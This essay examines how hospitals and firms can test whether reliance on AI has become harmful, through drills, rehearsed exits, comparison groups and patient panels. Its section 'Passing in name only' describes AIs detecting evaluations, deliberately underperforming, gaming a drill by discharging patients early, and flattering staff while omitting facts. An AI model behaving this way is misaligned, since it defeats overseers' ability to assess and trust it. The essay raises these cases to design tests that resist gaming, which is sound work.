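| Does it matter if a company can change AIs but can't do without AI? | What matters |
| Does the man's considered judgement outweigh his enjoyment? | What matters |

Evidence can, in principle, settle the factual questions. A software company could plant known faults in a copy of its codebase and have a team repair them without AI. Researchers could pay a random half of a group of app users to stay off it for a month, then compare the two halves. The grid is harder to test because nobody will cut off a country's power for an experiment, but the grid's operator could try manual operation in one region or on a simulator.

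Once people have chosen a baseline, they can estimate what would have happened under it, but they can't use that estimate to decide which baseline to choose. Suppose the woman's blood sugar is in the healthy range 75 percent of the time with the pump, but would be in that range 55 percent of the time had she stayed on injections, and 30 percent just after losing the pump. Compared with staying on injections, the pump gives her a net benefit of 20 points and a dependence deficit of 25. Compared with wearing the same pump and practising injections twice a year, which would also keep her at 75 percent, her present arrangement has no net benefit and a deficit of 45. She can use the first comparison to decide whether to have a pump and the second to decide how to use it.

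People can agree on the facts and the baseline and still disagree about what matters. One engineer may call the codebase safe because the company could move to a rival's AI in a week, while another calls it dangerous because nobody could maintain it without AI. Both claims may be true, and a successful switch would not reassure the second engineer, because the company would still need AI to maintain the code.

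Many disputes are of more than one kind. Researchers could measure the AI's influence on approval of the ministry's policies by giving some citizens its summaries and others summaries by independent writers. Suppose 80 percent of those who read the AI's summaries approve of closing the boards, against 60 percent of the others. The experiment would settle how much difference the AI's summaries made, but people could still disagree about whether 60 percent is enough to close 300 boards, especially if most of the remaining 40 percent live in the villages that relied on the boards.

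## Ways to combine the tests and to apply them

A board that applies all four tests may well get a mixed result, and it still has to decide whether to keep the AI. Suppose that treating 70 patients a day would cover every emergency in the hospital network, that no rival's AI could replace the current one within a month, and that nobody has asked the patients what they think. By the thresholds used for the insulin pump and the power grid, the network passes the retained ability test, fails the exit test and has no result for endorsement. It passes the recoverability test as long as its eight former planners are available to teach.

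### Four rules for reaching one judgement

The strictest rule requires the network to pass every test. Since no test implies another, each may detect a harm that the other three do not. Under this rule, failing the exit test is enough for the network to fail, whatever its patients think. The woman's reliance on her insulin pump fails for the same reason, which seems wrong when she accepts the risk and could remove most of it by keeping a nurse's phone number.

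Requiring a change to pass every test also causes more false alarms. Suppose each of the four tests detects harmful dependence 70 percent of the time and wrongly flags a good change 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, of harmful changes pass all four tests, but 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, of good changes fail at least one.

A board could instead give one test a veto and treat the others as advice. Di Santi and Florida's rule gives the veto to retained ability, since it forbids any gain in joint performance that lowers what people can do unaided. Recoverability is a better choice for the veto, because people who can regain what they gave up can correct most of their other mistakes. The network passes the recoverability test today but would fail it once the planners retired, even if the AI stayed the same. However, the companion app would also pass,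 because the man could give it up without lasting harm, even though he wishes he didn't use it. If exit had the veto, the network would fail today, so the board's choice of veto largely decides the case.

Weighing the failures against the benefit takes account of the people whom the network can treat only because of the AI. The network passes easily, since 274 days of use make up for the whole shortfall after a withdrawal. This rule goes wrong when a large benefit outweighs a catastrophe. Suppose a better AI let the network treat 280 patients a day but left it unable to treat anyone on the day the AI stopped. With the same recovery time, the break-even point would be

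105 × 548 / (2 × 175) ≈ 164 days.

The second AI therefore ranks higher under the rule, although people having heart attacks on the first night would find no working hospital. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that separate measures may be more informative than a single score, because economic benefit, oversight and the ability to recover can change in different directions.

The fourth rule is to choose the tests by the stakes and by how reversible a mistake would be. Canada's government does something similar for automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores each project and assigns it one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. An earlier version described decisions with little impact as "reversible and brief" and those with a very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". The tool does not measure dependence,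 but a hospital could sort its uses of AI in the same way. The economic reason for doing so, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), is that accurate oversight is expensive, so organisations should concentrate it on critical tasks and relax it for routine ones.

Under this rule, the network would have to prove that its staff could place emergency patients tonight without the AI. It would only have to show that it could afford to stop using the AI to order routine operations. It would need its strongest evidence before closing the planning office, because that step is the hardest to reverse. The network has already closed the office, so it could keep the AI on condition that it trains successors to the eight planners and finds a second supplier.

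The rule fails if people misjudge the stakes or if the stakes change. Google Cloud describes a set of servers that Google provided for testing and explicitly did not intend for real services. They could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to think about fixing them, so anyone sorting systems by their stakes would have put them near the bottom. But experimental services that used the servers gradually became critical, and more people came to rely on the servers even though their official status hadn't changed. When the servers went down for a few hours, it caused "widespread consternation".

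The best option is probably a mixture, in which an AI must meet a few minimum requirements and the board weighs everything else. The network could be required to cover every emergency on the night the AI stops and to return to 100 patients a day within an agreed time. Extra routine operations could not make up for failing either requirement. If the network met both, the board would weigh the cost of leaving and the views of patients against the 35 extra treatments a day. The board would decide how strict to make the requirements, and how often to check them, according to the stakes. This mixture accepts the insulin pump if the woman can reach a nurse, and it rejects the AI that leaves a hospital helpless. Somebody still has to choose the requirements, and the mixture doesn't settle the case of the companion app, where there is no emergency to cover and the man's own judgement should probably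 decide.

### Scheduled work without the AI

The most direct way to test retained ability is to switch the AI off and see what happens. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, recommends this for ordinary software. Users come to rely on the service they get, whatever the supplier promised, so they can become too dependent on an unusually reliable one. Google introduced planned outages of Chubby, an internal service that coordinates access to shared data. It also takes the test servers down every quarter. These outages expose new dependencies while they are still easy to remove.

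Hospitals have to consider the patients who arrive on days without the AI. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) gave junior doctors an AI every second day when they treated children outside normal hours at a hospital in Leipzig. The doctors' first diagnosis needed correcting in 8.6 percent of 405 cases without the AI and 5.7 percent of 262 cases with it. The correction led to a relevant change of treatment in 2.0 percent of cases without the AI and 0.4 percent with it. Both differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, treating 1,000 children without the AI would mean about 29 more first diagnoses that need correcting and 16 more relevant changes of treatment.

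At least two senior radiologists at the hospital reviewed every image the next day and recalled children when necessary, which limited the harm from mistakes. A planning drill could have a similar safeguard. The AI would keep making plans out of the staff's sight, and a safety officer would compare them with the staff's plans and stop the drill if someone was in danger. This would make the drill safer but less realistic, because no such officer would be there during a real failure.

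The network would lose 70 treatments on a full day without the AI. Four such days a year would mean losing 280, about 2 percent of the 12,775 extra treatments that the AI provides in a year. Many would be postponed routine operations, but some patients might get worse while they waited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes the less abrupt method of deliberately giving some tasks to people and accepting a little inefficiency to maintain their skills. Interruptions also have some theoretical support. In the model by Park and colleagues, which produced the result on 20 percent practice, periodic AI failures raise human capability 2.7-fold.

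How much a hospital can learn from a drill depends largely on its timing. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main information system for about 90 minutes to upgrade ordinary software, not as a drill. The shutdown began at 2 a.m., the departments had advance notice, and staff could use a separate emergency prescription program. They issued only 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. Choosing these conditions was a sensible way to protect patients, but a hospital that held its drills under them would learn little about a failure on a Monday morning.

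Surprise interruptions give better evidence of an AI's effect. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studies programmers during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, argues that a sudden loss of access allows more precise estimates than gradual adoption does. A hospital could compromise by telling staff the month of a drill but not the day, starting on one ward, and moving to busier hours only after drills in quiet hours go well. It should also measure harm during the drills. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, a study of a major computer failure at a British hospital, says there is limited evidence on how hospitals respond to such crises and recommends comparisons that could show the effect on safety. Planned interruptions make these comparisons easier because researchers can prepare. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* took this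 approach at three Swedish emergency departments during a planned update of their records system.

### A rehearsed exit

A drill shows what staff can do on a day without the AI, but the organisation can also rehearse an exit to find out whether it could leave for good. Financial regulators already require firms to test exit plans for important technology. The network could first run a rival's AI alongside its own for a month, without acting on the rival's plans. This would not affect patients, but the network would have to pay two suppliers and convert its records. It could then move one hospital to the rival's AI. If switching the whole network would mean losing 600 treatments, as assumed earlier, switching a hospital with a tenth of the patients would mean losing about 60.

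Some British hospitals had to switch AI tools because a supplier left the market. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) covers eight radiotherapy departments, where staff or an AI outline healthy organs on a scan so that the radiation can avoid them. Several departments moved to other AIs after the supplier of their tool, Mirada, withdrew. Another reported using three different tools in consecutive years. These departments evidently could switch, though the study did not set out to measure how hard switching was.

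The researchers wanted to compare AI with manual outlining, but found that returning the departments to manual work "was not feasible". They do not attribute this to lost skill, and a shortage of staff or time could explain it equally well. The AI had cut typical outlining time from three days to less than one. Yet patients typically waited 17 days from scan to treatment with the AI and 15 without it, and the difference was not significant, partly because review sessions took place at fixed times. The departments therefore had no measurable benefit in waiting times from an AI that they could not readily stop using. They did benefit in another way, because specialist doctors first reviewed only 38 percent of the AI's outlines, compared with all of the manual ones.

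A rehearsal limited to switching would not have revealed this, so the network should also rehearse withdrawal by having one hospital retrain planners and work without AI for several months. Timing the retraining would also test recoverability.

### A comparison group and a panel

A loss during a drill or an exit does not prove that people got worse, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress, so the network also needs a comparison group. Nobody had set up a comparison before adoption in the departments that Inverarity and colleagues studied, so they had to rely on two departments without AI and old records from some of the others. Only two of the departments that adopted AI reported auditing their procedures afterward.

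A comparison planned in advance gives stronger evidence. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for a randomised trial of fracture detection, which compares work in emergency and minor-injury units with the AI switched on and with it switched off. Local teams will monitor whether units keep to their assignment, which matters because doctors who secretly use AI would spoil the comparison. The trial can show what the AI adds, but a deficit caused by dependence would take years of use to appear.

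Patients in the comparison group miss out on the AI's benefits. If one hospital with a tenth of the network's patients never adopted the AI, it would provide 3.5 fewer treatments a day, or nearly 1,280 a year. The network could reduce this loss by introducing the AI in one hospital after another, in random order, and using the last hospitals as a comparison while they wait. But the comparison would end when the last hospital adopted the AI, perhaps before any skills had faded.

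For endorsement, the network could ask a panel of patients and staff to judge the AI before adoption and again some years later. New members, including some from hospitals without AI, would join for the second judgement, so that the panel included people the AI had not influenced. If forty people met for three days each time, the panel would take 240 person-days, and nobody would get worse treatment. There seems to be no published trial of such a panel for dependence on AI. The Leipzig study shows why the panel should do more than answer a survey. Of 650 families, 82 percent felt positive about AI as a support for doctors, but 61 percent also felt anxious about AI in medicine. A panel could ask what people were anxious about, and whether the results of a drill made them more or less anxious.

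### Passing in name only

Once a supplier's contract depends on these tests, the supplier has a reason to pass them with as little effort as possible. An AI rewarded in training for passing could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites research in which AIs recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed worse on a test than they could. The hospital's AI could influence a drill more subtly. If it knew the date, it might send patients home early the day before, so that staff began with empty beds and coped well.

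| Test | How to pass in name only | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Retained ability | Staff practise filling in old forms that no ward still uses | Outsiders choose the date and the cases |
| Exit | The contract allows immediate exit, but no rival can read the exported records | One hospital actually moves |
| Recoverability | The supplier writes a training manual that nobody has ever taught from | Newer nurses learn from it, and someone times them |
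| Endorsement | The AI flatters staff, and its summaries leave out the fall to 70 | The panel gets its facts from people outside the hospital and the supplier |

Even an accurate score can reflect the wrong skill. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes two learning histories that leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68 percent, but able to make up for different AI failures. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Working without it, one group of nurses gets 80 of those 100 cases and 600 of the other 900 right, while another group gets 20 and 660 right. Both groups score 680, but the first would be four times as good at catching the AI's mistakes. The retained-ability test should therefore report accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets wrong.

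Di Santi and Florida suggest two further checks, which they tried only in their simulation. One makes familiar tasks unexpectedly harder, and the other changes the mix of tasks. Staff who had merely memorised the annual drill would probably do badly on both.

Written requirements are easier to satisfy than any of these trials. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a checklist for limiting over-reliance and deskilling. An organisation should, for example, provide training on what people and AIs can and cannot do, discourage staff from treating AI output as infallible, and periodically reassess how they rely on it. These measures are reasonable, but the hospital network could meet all three with a short course, a memo and an annual meeting, and still be unable to plan for more than 70 patients a day.

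No experiment has compared how well different combinations of tests resist this kind of gaming, so we can only argue for one combination over another. A rehearsed exit seems to complement a drill, because staff who have kept only a useless skill will struggle once they have to run a hospital for months. The comparison group adds a standard that the supplier can't lower by training the network's staff badly. A panel that sees the results of the drill and the exit is harder to win over with pleasant service. Together, these tests make deception more expensive, because a supplier would have to arrange empty beds, readable records, competent trainees and a well-informed panel at the same time, and might spend less by providing a service that is really beneficial.

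That argument fails if the tests share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks may fail together when they rely on the same model, data or mistaken assumption, and that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. If the AI's records supplied the patient counts for the drill, the exit, the comparison and the panel, one distortion in them could corrupt all four tests. Someone at each hospital should count patients independently of the AI, and the fallback should run on equipment that would keep working if the AI failed.

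### Who runs the tests and who has to prove the case

The supplier knows the AI best but has the most to gain if it passes. The hospital has the staff and the patients, but its managers may want to justify buying the AI. Outsiders have less to gain but can't safely run a ward. It would be reasonable for hospital staff to carry out the drills, outsiders to choose the cases and score the results, and the supplier to provide the data. A regulator could require the same tests of every hospital, so that none loses patients to a competitor that skips the tests.

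Canada divides the work similarly for automated government decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before putting a system into use. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The scheduled reviews matter most for cases like Google's test servers, where the system stays the same while people come to rely on it. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists eligible experts from governments, universities, advocacy groups, labour unions and outside companies. It also recommends consulting affected groups where possible for systems above the lowest impact level.

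Many cases depend on who bears the burden of proof, because the evidence is often too weak to satisfy either side. In the Leipzig study, the results were compatible with anything from 63 percent fewer corrected diagnoses with the AI to 19 percent more. The hospital could not prove from these results that the AI helped, nor could critics prove that it didn't. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a trial large enough to settle the question would be worth the effort, given how little the AI was likely to add at a hospital like theirs.

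There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on those who adopt the AI, because they choose the change, hold most of the data and usually receive the benefits, while patients may not know that an AI is involved. But nobody can prove in advance that planners will keep their skills for ten years. If the network had to wait for such proof, it would forgo 35 treatments a day.

The burden of proof could instead depend on how easily each step can be reversed. The network should be free to try the AI in one hospital, with the planning office still open, unless objectors can identify a serious danger. Before it closes the office, the network should have to show that staff can cover emergencies and that it could rebuild the office in an acceptable time. Its permission would lapse after a few years unless the network passed the tests again.

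This arrangement also deals with a problem that arises after adoption. Once the office has closed, removing the AI becomes dangerous, and the supplier can fairly demand strong evidence before anyone does it. But if the network were then also excused from justifying its dependence, it could escape that duty by closing the office early. The people who closed the office should still have to prove that the network can do without the AI, or pay to restore that ability while the AI keeps running.
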